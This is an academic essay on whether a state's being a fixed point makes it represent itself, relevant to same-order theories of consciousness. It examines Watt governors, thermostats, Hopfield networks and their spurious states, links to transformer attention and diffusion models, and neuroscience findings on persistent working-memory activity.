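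In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel answers four of van Gelder's arguments against treating the governor's arm angle as a representation of engine speed. Van Gelder first argues that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they still rely on one, because the flywheel's speed could not move the valve directly and Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve could use. Van Gelder also argues that correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but says the valve's use of the arm angle supplies what is missing. Van Gelder's third argument is that the angle and the speed are not properly correlated, because the arms lag behind the speed except at equilibrium. Bechtel treats the lag as partial misrepresentation, which he says any account of representation should allow for. Van Gelder's deepest objection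 is that the arm angle and the engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considers too subtle for the notion of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing cannot stand in for something it also helps to change.

Bechtel's reply about the lag seems right. Once the engine has settled at its fixed point, the lag disappears and the arm angle matches the speed, so settling makes the representation accurate. But the arms must already represent the speed while it is changing, because otherwise the lag could not make the representation inaccurate. The arms also represent the speed of the flywheel, not their own angle.

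Weinberger points out that a governed engine settles at a somewhat lower speed as the load increases, although the governor is commonly described as holding the speed constant. The arms can let in more steam only by dropping, and they drop only if the engine slows. The heated room settles below 20 for much the same reason. The settled speed therefore carries information about the load, as the settled room temperature does about the weather.

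### Accepting the consequence

Someone could accept that a pendulum represents itself but deny that it is conscious. Same-order theory is about mental states, and Kriegel requires that a conscious state be "suitably" monitored, which leaves room for further conditions. The drawback is that whatever makes a state mental, or its monitoring suitable, would then explain why people are conscious and pendulums are not.

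A bolder reply, which David Chalmers takes seriously in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, is that simple systems might have some experience. Lloyd had proposed a small artificial neural network as a model of conscious experience, and Chalmers asks why anyone should stop there, since a thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. The most essential feature of human color vision seems to be that it makes certain discriminations and uses the results to control behavior. A thermostat does something similar with hot and cold, so Chalmers thinks it "just possible" that there is something it is like to be one.

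Chalmers doesn't think it helps to say that consciousness requires complexity. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction require it, and anyone who makes the same claim about consciousness needs to identify what the complexity makes possible. *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?* describes both Chalmers's view that experience is a property of information processing and the later integrated information theory as a radical panpsychism that assigns some consciousness to virtually everything.

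Chalmers's discussion of the thermostat gives the fixed-point proposal limited support. Chalmers considers the thermostat because it distinguishes temperatures and acts on the difference, which it does whether or not the room's temperature has settled. A pendulum that controls nothing would not qualify on those grounds. Chalmers also finds it plausible that a creature could have experiences while thinking only about the world and never about its own states. A same-order theorist who used the argument would have to explain how the thermostat represents itself.

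Other theories of consciousness have a liberality problem too. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 views of consciousness to assess the evidence about AI systems, and notes that a system could satisfy each view in fairly trivial ways. Theorists developed most of these views for humans, so it is unclear how strictly to apply their requirements to other systems. The fixed-point proposal is worse off than most, though, because its trivial cases follow directly from its only requirement.

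### Adding conditions

Requiring stability excludes the upright pendulum but still admits the hanging pendulum, the room with the proportional heater and the governed engine. It also admits one of Weinberger's examples, a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Deeper water drains faster, so the level settles where the outflow equals the inflow, and it returns there if someone pours in an extra bucketful. Weinberger points out that a simple pendulum also has stabilizing negative feedback, which people often use to explain the governor.

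Perhaps the system must also have been able to settle somewhere else. This condition is better motivated, because, as McCarthy says, there is no information without a space of possibilities. He would assign no beliefs to stones that don't change or behave. The hanging pendulum fails the condition, since it ends up in the same position from practically every starting state, and its final position carries no information about where it started. A marble dropped into an egg carton meets the condition, since it has 12 places to settle and its position can carry up to about 3.6 bits. So does a light switch, which has two stable positions. But the condition excludes the room with the proportional heater, which has only one attractor for a given outdoor temperature. That seems backwards, since the thermostat was a better candidate for representing something than the marble.

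Requiring a learned or selected function excludes the marble, unless someone is using it to represent something, such as a score. If deliberate design counts as selection, the thermostat, the governor and a builder's plumb line all meet the requirement. A plumb line is a damped pendulum that people use at rest, and it represents the vertical accurately only after it has settled. Among these devices, it is the best case for treating a fixed point as a representation, but it represents a direction in space, not its own state.

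A system can also settle at a fixed point that does not fulfil its function. If the heater's function is to keep the room at 20 °C and the room settles at 16 °C, the temperature is steady but the heater is failing. Weinberger notes a debate over whether set points are goals of the system itself or features that people attribute to it. On either view, the temperature at which the room settles does not determine the goal.

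In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) proposes that a candidate subject is a continuing physical process that must itself inherit the constraints created by its own discriminations. Khadangi conjectures that meeting this condition is necessary and sufficient for the most minimal kind of experience. Settling can work against the condition, because a settled state keeps no trace of the past except which attractor the system reached. A system that never settles can also keep traces of its past.

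Bechtel requires a representational state to have a consumer that relies on the information it carries. The hanging pendulum and the bathtub have no consumer unless someone puts them to use. In the thermostat, the furnace switch relies on the sensor, and in the governor, the valve relies on the arms. Horsman and colleagues likewise hold that a system computes only if it does so for some entity, which need not be alive or conscious. On their account, the thing under control fills this role in a control system, as the engine does for the governor, so thermostats and governors compute.

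The consumer condition works well for representations of other things but is too easily met when a state is supposed to represent itself. Bechtel quotes Allen Newell's definition, on which X designates Y relative to a process P if, when P takes X as input, P's behavior depends on Y. If Y is X, any process whose behavior depends on its input satisfies the definition. Every such input then designates itself, settled or not, so the liberality objection applies again.

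Bechtel's notion of a stand-in is more demanding, but it is hard to see how a state could stand in for itself. Watt needed the arms because the valve could not use the flywheel's speed directly. A process that takes in a whole state already has that state, so it needs no stand-in. A process with access to only part of the state might need one, and that part could then stand in for the whole. This would fit the version of same-order theory in which one part of a conscious state represents another. Shiller and colleagues' indicator for self-representation is also more demanding, because it requires a system to have internal models of itself that are distinct from its models of other things. Neither a simple thermostat nor the governor has such a model.

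### Necessary but not sufficient

Suppose that some combination of these conditions correctly admits human experiences and excludes pendulums, bathtubs and thermostats. If all of these systems were at fixed points, the added conditions would explain the difference between them. The defender then has to explain what the fixed point adds. If the same conditions would classify the cases the same way without it, the theory doesn't need the equation x = f(x).

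The defender can answer that a fixed point is necessary but not sufficient, just as oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire even though most oxygen isn't burning. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg holds a similar view about resonance, a state in which groups of neurons keep one another active. He thinks that all conscious states are resonant, but that some resonant states are not conscious.

We can test whether a fixed point is necessary by removing it and keeping the other conditions. A system doesn't need a fixed point to represent something other than itself. The sensor in McCarthy's on-off thermostat represents the room even though the room's temperature keeps cycling, and the governor's arms represent the engine's speed while that speed is still changing.

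The defender has a stronger argument about self-representation. When one part of a system reflects another with a delay, as the governor's arms reflect the engine's speed, settling removes the mismatch. A state at a fixed point could therefore represent its own present condition exactly, although a part that predicted the changes correctly could do this too. It is less clear why a conscious state would need such accuracy. Kriegel's later theory allows much larger errors than being a moment out of date, as in the case of the banana that tastes of strawberry.

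## Hopfield networks: stored memories and spurious states

Hopfield networks are a better test than pendulums of whether being a fixed point changes what a state is about, because few people think a resting pendulum's position is about anything. Some of a Hopfield network's fixed points are memories that somebody stored and others are not, so we can compare two states that both satisfy x = f(x) but seem to differ in content.

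### The 1982 model

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) proposed a memory that could recover a whole item from part of it, such as a full reference to a physics paper from one author's name and the year. The memory is a system with many stable states, one for each item. A partial item is a starting state near one of these stable states, and the system fills in the rest by settling into it.

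Each of the network's N units has the value +1 or −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, but most later authors use ±1, which simplifies the formulas.) A pattern ξ is a list of N such values. To store some patterns, one sets the weight between units i and j to

W_ij = (1/N) Σ ξ_i ξ_j

where the sum runs over the patterns, and sets every W_ii to zero so that no unit acts on itself. In matrix notation, W = (1/N) Σ ξξᵀ with a zero diagonal. Two units that agree in most of the patterns get a positive weight, and two that usually disagree get a negative one. The rule is Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that neurons strengthen their connections when they are active together.

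The field on a unit is the weighted sum of the other units' values, h_i = Σ W_ij x_j. Units update asynchronously, one at a time in random order, and each update sets the unit to the sign of its field. A state is a fixed point if every unit has the sign of its field.

To show that the network must reach such a state, Hopfield defined an energy, E = −½xᵀWx. The part of this sum that involves unit i is −x_i h_i. A unit flips only when its value and its field have opposite signs, so the flip changes this part from |h_i| to −|h_i| and leaves the rest unchanged. Each flip therefore lowers the energy by 2|h_i|. Since there are only 2^N states, the energy can't keep falling, and the network must eventually stop changing. The argument depends on the weights being symmetric (W_ij = W_ji), which the storage rule guarantees.

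### Three memories and a mixture

A network of eight units is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it stores the first three patterns in this table:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern 2 | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Pattern 3 | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
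| Majority vote | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| Field in pattern 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Field in majority vote | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −1.125 |

The overlap of two states is the average of the products of their values. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they agree on half the units and −1 if they are opposites. The field on a unit is the sum of its values in the three patterns, each multiplied by the state's overlap with that pattern, minus 3/8 of the unit's current value. The last term is there because the zero diagonal removes the unit's effect on itself. The three patterns have zero overlap with one another, so when the network is in pattern 1, the field on each unit is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 times the unit's value. Each field has the same sign as its unit's value, so pattern 1 is a fixed point, with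 E = −½ × 8 × 0.625 = −2.5. Patterns 2 and 3 are also fixed points, with the same energy.

The fourth row is a mixture of the three stored patterns, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of them. The mixture has an overlap of 0.5 with each pattern. All three patterns agree on unit 1, so the field there is 3 × 0.5 − 0.375 = 1.125. They split two to one on unit 2, so the field there is 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125. The other fields are calculated in the same way, and each has the same sign as its unit, so the mixture is also a fixed point, with E = −½(2 × 1.125 + 6 × 0.125) = −1.5. It is a spurious state, which means the network can settle into it although it matches none of the stored patterns.

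The network has 256 states, of which 14 are fixed points: the three stored patterns, their inverses (with every sign reversed), and eight mixtures. Each mixture is a majority vote of the three patterns, taken after inverting some, all or none of them. If the network starts in a random state and updates its units in random order, it ends in a mixture about 51% of the time. Even when it starts in a stored pattern with one wrong unit, it recovers the pattern only half the time and otherwise ends in a mixture.

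(If all eight units update at once, the energy argument no longer applies. From the state (+,−,−,+,−,+,+,−), which has zero overlap with all three patterns, every unit flips at every step, and the network alternates between this state and its inverse forever.)

Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85% of the trials ended in a stored pattern or its inverse, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in what Hopfield called "stable states of no obvious meaning". Larger networks with fewer patterns per unit recall stored patterns more reliably.

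Many of these spurious states have a recognizable structure. According to *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025), the most common are mixtures of an odd number of patterns. Gayrard (2025), in *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks*, proved that such mixtures are fixed points in Hopfield's model and in two later versions with much larger capacities, provided that the number of patterns doesn't grow too fast with the number of units. Gayrard conjectures that, under the same condition, the mixtures are the only fixed points. For any three random patterns in a very large network, the units fall into eight nearly equal groups according to their signs in those patterns. Each group behaves like one unit of the eight-unit example, so the mixture again overlaps each pattern by about 0.5. With 100 stored patterns, there are about 1.3 million three-pattern mixtures.

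### What the mixture is about

Pattern 1 and the mixture both have a residual of exactly zero, so x = f(x) holds for both and can't explain any difference in what they are about. Accounts of content differ on what would explain it.

If learning history determines what a state represents, pattern 1 represents whatever caused someone to store it. It's harder to say what the mixture represents. Suppose the network starts in pattern 1 with unit 4 flipped. It recovers pattern 1 if unit 4 updates before unit 5, but ends in the mixture if unit 5 updates first. In the second case, it's natural to call the mixture a faulty recall of pattern 1. But if the network reached the mixture from a random start, there was no pattern for it to recall, and the mixture seems to represent nothing.

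In a recurrent network, the state an input produces also depends on what the network was doing before. The neuroscientist von Stein, in *Does the Brain Represent the World?*, treats this dependence as a reason to reject the usual picture, on which past learning assigns each input its own pattern of activity. Von Stein instead takes representations to be stabilities in the interaction between an organism and its surroundings. A Hopfield network running by itself has no such interaction, so on this view neither its memories nor its mixtures would represent anything.

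Resemblance is a more permissive criterion. By resemblance alone, the mixture represents a blend of the three patterns, but pattern 1, a stored memory, equally represents a blend of three mixtures. It is the majority vote of (+,+,+,−,+,−,−,−), (+,+,−,+,−,+,−,−) and (+,−,+,+,−,−,+,−), and it overlaps each of them by 0.5.

If fixed points represent themselves, as proposed, then pattern 1 and the mixture both represent themselves correctly.

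A same-order theorist could welcome this. A vivid false memory is presumably as conscious as a true one, so the self-directed part should be the same in both, while learning history or resemblance accounts for the rest. This reply is reasonable, but a theorist who gives it grants that being a fixed point does not explain what a memory is of. Nor does the network's working as a memory support the self-directed part, since the network would work the same way if its states were only about the stored patterns.

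The inverse of pattern 1 is also a fixed point with the same energy, because reversing every unit reverses every field. Storing the inverse would have produced the same weights, since the product of two values doesn't change when both change sign. It is therefore impossible to tell from the network alone which of the two somebody stored. This is a further problem for anyone who hopes to find content in the network as it is now.

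The same can happen with memories and mixtures. If we store (+,−,−,+,−,+,+,−) as a fourth pattern alongside the first three, most of the weights cancel, leaving four pairs of units (1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, 4 and 5) that inhibit each other with a weight of −0.5. This network has 16 fixed points, all with E = −2: the four patterns, their inverses and the eight mixtures from before. Storing four of those mixtures instead, the three listed above and (−,+,+,+,−,−,−,+), gives identical weights. The four original patterns are then spurious states and four of the mixtures are memories, although the update map, fixed points and energies are the same.

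So in this case, a theory that gives memories and spurious states different contents has to use more than the network's present dynamics, either the network's past or how something else uses its states.

### Beyond the capacity limit

Three patterns is a heavy load for eight units, and the network can store them only because they have zero overlap. Random patterns overlap slightly, so each one adds some noise to the fields that keep the others stable. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, almost all the patterns were stable when five were stored. With 15, about half settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to quite different states. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N patterns for a network of N units.

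Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to derive a limit of about 0.138N stored patterns for very large networks. Just below the limit, the network settles near a stored pattern with about 1.5% of the units wrong, so the state represents the pattern slightly inaccurately. If the state also represents itself, it does so with perfect accuracy, so the pattern and the state itself would have to be two separate contents. The recall errors are evidence only that the state represents the pattern.

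Above the limit, the states near the stored patterns abruptly stop being stable. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), more spurious mixtures take their place, along with glassy states that do not correspond to a combination of any finite number of patterns. Even after losing all its memories, the network still settles into a state that satisfies x = f(x), because the energy argument holds for any symmetric weights.

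Low energy is not a reliable sign that a fixed point represents something. In the first eight-unit network, the memories do have lower energy than the mixtures. But Amit and colleagues found that between about 0.051N and 0.138N patterns, the glassy states have lower energy than the memories, even though the memories are still stable and retrievable.

The fields can nevertheless carry information about what kind of state the network is in. In the eight-unit example, they are all equal in size in a memory and unequal in a mixture. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025), in *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, trained simple classifiers to use such differences. They chose 20 prototype patterns for a network of 256 units, made 100 noisy copies of each by flipping every unit with probability 0.2, and stored only the copies.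 The 2,000 copies far exceeded the network's capacity and were unstable, but the unstored prototypes became stable. A typical classifier, given the sorted energies of the individual units, recognized 96% of the prototypes and 99% of the other spurious states. However, only about 3% of the states it labeled as prototypes were prototypes, mostly because it mislabeled many of the far more numerous copies.

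The classifier is a separate system, and the researchers had to train it on states whose kinds they already knew. Hopfield had noticed a similar need in 1982. When he overloaded a network of 100 units with 500 patterns, none of the patterns was stable, but more units flipped at first when the network started from an unfamiliar state than from a familiar one. Hopfield wrote that only further neurons or devices measuring the group's average activity could read out this difference. In both cases, information about the state is available, but settling does not supply a consumer to use it.

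### Modern Hopfield networks

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, let the units take any real value and replaced the sign update with

x_new = P softmax(βPᵀx)

where the columns of the matrix P are the stored patterns. The update first scores each pattern by how well it matches the current state. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the new state is the average of the patterns with those weights. A large β gives nearly all the weight to the best match, while a small β spreads it out. The number of random patterns that such a network can store grows exponentially with the number of units.

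The single unit with f(x) = tanh(2x) is a network of this kind. If it stores the one-unit patterns +1 and −1 and β is 2, the weights on the patterns are e^(2x) and e^(−2x), each divided by their sum, and the weighted average is tanh(2x). The settled value 0.9575 is the network's retrieved version of +1, slightly off because the other pattern always keeps a little weight. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) notes that softmax prevents exact convergence to a stored pattern. If someone actually stored +1 in the unit, that learning history makes 0.9575 a representation of +1, not of itself.

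The unstable fixed point at 0 is the average of the two patterns. If β is less than 1, this point is stable and is the only fixed point, so the network converges to the average from any start. The three eight-unit patterns behave similarly. With β = 0.25, every start leads to their average, (1, ⅓, ⅓, −⅓, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓, −1), which has the same signs as the spurious mixture of the 1982 model. With β = 1, this average is unstable, and a single update from a pattern with one wrong unit puts at least 96% of the weight on the right pattern.

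Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish fixed points near one pattern, a global fixed point that averages all the patterns, and metastable states that average a group of similar patterns. They also show that the update is the same operation as attention in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In attention, each token (a word or part of one) has a query, which the model scores against the keys of the tokens in the text. It applies softmax to turn the scores into weights, then uses them to average the tokens' values. The query corresponds to the state and the keys to the stored patterns, but attention also uses a final matrix to convert keys to values.

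An attention layer performs only one update, so the equivalence does not mean that a transformer reaches a fixed point. If the patterns are well separated, one update lands very close to a fixed point, but the layer does not test whether a second update would change the result. Ramsauer and colleagues inferred how the attention heads of BERT, a 2018 language model, were operating from the number of tokens needed to make up 90% of the softmax weight. Many heads in the lower layers averaged over more than half of the tokens, while heads in the middle layers often averaged over small groups.

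A transformer computes its stored patterns afresh from each text, so they are not lasting memories either. Averaging several of them is often useful, for instance when a later layer uses a summary of a sentence. This sort of averaged state counts as a failure of recall in the 1982 model, but it can be the right output in a transformer because the rest of the system uses it differently.

### When spurious states are useful

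A prototype can be useful even though nobody stored it, because it can stand for a whole category of examples. It would be odd to say that it represents nothing just because it was never among the training patterns. Someone who thinks a state's content depends on its learning history can say that the training examples jointly gave the prototype its content. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) describes an attractor with a similar history, which drew in three different training inputs partway through training. The paper classes attractors of this sort as incorrectly formed memories.

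A network can also form attractors for examples that were not stored. In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024), each stored example combines features from a common set. With enough examples, the features themselves become attractors. With still more, new mixtures of the features also become attractors, and some of these correctly match unseen examples built from the same features, even though they are spurious states by the usual definition.

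*Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The paper treats generating an image as an attempt to recall one from the training data. In an idealized model, the energy has the same form as that of a modern Hopfield network, with the training images as the stored patterns and the amount of noise corresponding to 1/β. With two training images, the energy has a minimum at each when there is little noise, but can have a single minimum between them when there is more, as in the one-unit network when β is small.

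To look for spurious states in real models, Pham and colleagues trained diffusion models on 38 different amounts of data from each of four image collections. They generated four times as many images as each model had trained on and looked for near-duplicates. An image close to a training image counted as memorized. An image with a near-duplicate among the generated images but not in the training data counted as spurious, since the model had apparently arrived at nearly the same new image twice. The rest counted as generalized. Models trained on little data mostly reproduced it, while those trained on a lot mostly produced new images. Spurious images were most common at intermediate amounts of data. One spurious image showed a shirt with a single sleeve, though the training shirts had either two sleeves or none.

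Pham and colleagues define these spurious states only by their having a basin of attraction, and don't claim that they are mixtures. They also found that memorized and spurious images had much larger basins than generalized ones, which lie in nearly flat regions of the energy where the model rarely produces the same image twice. A model that generalizes well is thus less likely to end in an isolated attractor, so the quality of its images of shirts or churches doesn't depend on returning to exactly the same state.

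Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, argues that spurious states are the first sign of generalization, but does not claim to prove that they cause it. The thesis also covers text diffusion models, which repair sentences containing some wrong tokens. These models need not have an energy function, but they still have basins of attraction. As the training set grows, the basins around training sentences shrink and those around unseen sentences expand, until the model restores both equally well. Pham regards the two kinds of basin as the same kind of object. If they are, whether the model memorized a sentence or generalized to it depends on its training data, and can't be determined just from the fact that the model returns to that sentence.

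## Reverberating cell assemblies and persistent working-memory activity

The idea that a brain could hold a memory in a self-sustaining state is older than Hopfield's model. In the 1930s the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó traced the branches of neurons and described closed chains, in which each neuron excites the next and the last excites the first. An impulse in such a loop might keep circulating after its trigger had gone. Donald Hebb built on this in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), proposing that the learning rule now named after him binds neurons into cell assemblies, and that an active assembly sustains its own activity for a while after the stimulus ends. This reverberation would hold the memory until slower changes in the connections made it permanent.

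### How an assembly stays on

Neuroscientists often model an assembly with a single equation for its average firing rate r:

τ dr/dt = −r + φ(wr + I)

Here w is how strongly the assembly excites itself, I is input from elsewhere, φ is an S-shaped function that converts total input into a firing rate, and τ sets how quickly the rate responds. The rate r stops changing when r = φ(wr + I), which has the form x = f(x).

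Suppose the highest possible rate is 40 spikes per second, φ(u) = 40/(1 + e^(−(u − 20)/5)), τ is 100 milliseconds and there is no input. If the feedback is weak, with w = 0.4, the only fixed point is at about 0.8 spikes per second, and any burst of activity dies away. With w = 1 there are three fixed points, at about 0.85, 20 and 39.15. The low and high rates are stable, and 20 is the border between their basins. (These are the fixed points of tanh(2x) again on a different scale, with r = 20 + 20x.)

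A unit like this can store a memory of a past input. If it is resting at the low rate and receives an input of 10 for 300 milliseconds, its rate rises to about 30. After the input ends, the rate keeps rising to 39 and stays there. If the same input lasts only 200 milliseconds, the rate reaches about 16 and then returns to the low rate. Once the unit is at the high rate, an inhibitory input of −10 for 300 milliseconds returns it to the low rate.

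Two stable rates can store a yes or a no, but some memories are of quantities. If φ(u) = u and w is exactly 1, the terms −r and wr cancel, leaving τ dr/dt = I. The rate then changes only during input and stays where the input left it, so every rate is a fixed point when there is no input. In a network of many units, such fixed points can form a line in the space of states, called a line attractor. Without input, activity that strays from the line returns to it, and activity on the line stays where it is.

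The usual example of a line attractor is the circuit that keeps the eyes still after they have moved. In *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014) note that line attractors explain many observations of this circuit, but show that many different mixtures of excitation and inhibition are consistent with one. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) found approximate line-attractor dynamics in the hypothalamus of male mice during aggression. The dynamics can only be approximate because a perfect line attractor requires w to be exactly 1. The stored rate decays with a time constant of 10 seconds if w is 0.99, and 2 seconds if it is 0.95.

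Every state on a perfect line attractor satisfies x = f(x), but each corresponds to a different eye position. The states differ in their location on the line and in how the eye muscles respond to them.

### Recordings during the delay

In a delayed-response task, an animal sees a cue, waits a few seconds after it disappears, and then responds according to what it saw. Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander found that cooling monkeys' prefrontal cortex impaired their performance on such a task. As Wang recounts in *50 years of mnemonic persistent activity* (2021), they then recorded from single neurons there and reported in 1971 that many fired faster throughout the delay. One neuron stayed active for almost the entire length of delays longer than a minute.

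The monkeys in these early studies were free to move their eyes, so they could have stared at the right place instead of remembering it. Wang's essay *Discovering spatial working memory fields in prefrontal cortex* (2005) explains how Shintaro Funahashi, Charles Bruce and Patricia Goldman-Rakic dealt with this in 1989. Their monkeys had to keep looking at a central spot while a cue flashed off to one side and during the delay that followed, then move their eyes to where the cue had been. Of 288 neurons, 87 changed their firing during the delay, and 50 of these fired faster for at least one cue location. Each such neuron had a memory field, a region of space for which it fired most. When the cue fell in a neuron's memory field but the monkey looked to the wrong place, the neuron's delay activity had been disrupted.

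Activity that lasts through a delay might still be a slowly fading trace. An attractor should also restore the activity after a disturbance, and Inagaki and colleagues tested this in mice in 2019. The mice learned to lick left or right after a short delay, depending on a cue. During the delay, activity in a frontal area that prepares movements moved toward one of two end points, one for each direction. When the researchers used light to shift the activity briefly, it usually returned to the same end point. Sometimes it went to the other one, and the mouse then licked the wrong way. A ball in a landscape with two valleys would behave similarly, and these responses to disturbance are much better evidence for discrete attractors than a steady firing rate would be.

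A more recent mouse experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making*, a tone signaled whether mice should respond to a whisker touch. After the "go" tone, activity in two frontal areas settled into an apparent fixed point within about 200 milliseconds, while activity in three sensory areas looped back to near where it had started.

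There is also evidence that loops between neurons sustain the activity. Wang reports that injecting current into a single neuron did not switch off its persistent firing, though one would expect it to if the cell sustained the firing on its own. Modelers had predicted that reverberation needs slow excitatory connections that use NMDA receptors, and a drug that blocks one type of NMDA receptor nearly abolished the persistent activity in monkeys.

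Some neurons can keep firing on their own. Saber Marouf, Reboreda and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory*, reduced the amount of an ion channel called TRPC4 in the hippocampus of mice. In brain slices, fewer of the treated cells could continue firing after a brief trigger. In living mice, firing that normally lasts through a 30-second delay in a maze tended to fade early, and the animals chose correctly about 60% of the time instead of 80%. So a self-sustaining state does not require a loop through other neurons. If being self-sustaining made a state self-representing, a single cell with the right channels might have such a state.

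### Silent synapses, bursts and changing codes

Persistent firing may also be partly an artifact of averaging. If a neuron fired one short burst per trial, at a random time in the delay, the average over a hundred trials would look like steady firing. Mikael Lundqvist and colleagues reported in 2016 that fast rhythms in the monkey prefrontal cortex come in brief bursts on single trials. *Frontotemporal bursting supports human working memory* extends the idea to humans and notes that these bursts coincide with spikes related to the remembered item.

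In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo and colleagues suggested that synapses could hold a memory between bursts of firing. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up in its terminals, and its connections are stronger for a second or so afterward. A cue would therefore leave one assembly primed, and a later signal sent equally to the whole network would reactivate only that assembly. Mark Stokes later developed this into a general account of "activity-silent" working memory.

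Researchers have tested the reawakening in people. In one experiment that Wang describes, participants remembered a face and a word, and a cue indicated which would be tested first. Brain scans soon showed no trace of the uncued item, but it reappeared when a second cue made it relevant. A magnetic pulse to the brain could also bring back an item. But brain scans measure blood flow rather than spikes, so they might miss weak firing.

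Wang accepts that synapses can hold a passive trace but doubts that this amounts to working memory, which also requires ignoring distractions and manipulating what is held. A synaptic trace is strongest for whatever came last, relevant or not. Rademaker (2026), in *Top-down feedback can explain the existence of working memory traces*, reached a similar result for models of the visual cortex. With only short-term synaptic changes, the model briefly retained any input, whereas feedback from higher areas could maintain the relevant item through distraction. According to Wang, networks that learn a task from scratch rely on synaptic traces when delays are short, and develop persistent activity when delays are long or when they must transform the remembered item, for instance by rotating a direction through 90 degrees.

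Working memory can also be coded dynamically, with the pattern of activity that carries the memory changing during the delay. In *The claustrum contributes to working memory maintenance in mice*, activity in the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, distinguished the cues during delays of up to 30 seconds, but the population's activity kept changing throughout. Wang thinks much of this variation is compatible with attractors, which can be oscillations or even chaotic patterns. In two monkey experiments, individual neurons' firing rates rose and fell during the delay, but a particular combination of those rates stayed nearly constant for each remembered item, so only that combination was at or near a fixed point.

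Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded 8,225 units (single neurons or small clusters) in the prefrontal cortex of three monkeys, with enough recorded at once to examine single trials. They trained a classifier to tell from the firing at each moment which of two opposite locations a monkey was remembering. The classifier's confidence switched between "On" states lasting about 190 milliseconds on average and "Off" states lasting about 150. In Off states, firing fell to its spontaneous level and carried almost no information about the cue.

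The memory survived these lapses, so Panichello and colleagues looked for it in the connections between neurons. They identified pairs in which one neuron tended to fire just after the other, and found that these pairs differed depending on the cue, even in data from Off states alone. This fits the synaptic theory, but the method infers connections from the timing of spikes, so it can't show what happens when the neurons are completely silent.

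Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, drew a more traditional conclusion from data on two monkeys. They pooled the spikes of neurons with the same preferred location and measured the longest gaps. If the neurons fell silent together, these gaps should be longer than in artificial trials made by mixing spikes from different trials. They weren't, and the firing was, if anything, more regular than chance. The neurons seemed to fire at different times, so the group stayed active even though few individual neurons did. But they also found off states, in which the neurons' tuning to location weakened by about 78%. Tuning in the prefrontal cortex was about 12% weaker when parietal neurons were in an off state, and parietal tuning was 30% weaker when prefrontal neurons were in one. Off states were also linked to errors.

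The two groups agree that information in the firing comes and goes, but disagree about how completely it disappears. Part of the disagreement may be due to scale, because a probe samples a small patch of cortex, and a memory that has faded from one patch may still be active in another.

Most of the 2026 work no longer treats persistent firing and silent traces as competing explanations. *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory* (2026) describes them as complementary and examines what determines whether a silent trace reactivates the network or stays latent. In the model of *A single inference process underlies the behavior and neural circuits* (2026), firing represents the expected strength of each memory, and a rapidly changing state of the circuit represents the uncertainty. The paper's simulations do not show that the circuit could recover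 an item after complete silence. As far as I can tell, nobody has established how much of an ordinary memory a brain can keep without any firing.

The outcome matters for the fixed-point proposal because, during a truly silent period, the neurons' activity would be at its resting fixed point, which is the same whatever the animal is remembering. The memory would be in the synapses, and the activity state satisfying x = f(x) would carry no information about it. One could include synaptic strengths in the state, but then the state would not be at a fixed point, because the synaptic trace is decaying.

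### What the sustained activity is about

Neuroscientists usually say that delay activity represents the past cue, because the firing differs with the cue's location and the monkey later uses it to decide where to look. But in the standard task the monkey looks to where the cue appeared, so the activity might instead represent the planned eye movement. In 1993 Funahashi, Matthew Chafee and Goldman-Rakic separated these possibilities by training monkeys to look in the direction opposite to the cue. Activity in most of the prefrontal neurons depended on the cue's location rather than the direction of the eye movement.

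Persistent activity represents different things elsewhere in the brain. In the mouse experiment with two end points, Wang takes the activity to represent the coming lick, because the mouse can choose a direction as soon as it has the cue. In the hippocampus, Saber Marouf and colleagues found that persistent firing represented where the mouse was at that moment, not what it had to remember. So self-sustaining activity can represent the past, the future or the present, and we can't tell which just from the fact that it sustains itself.

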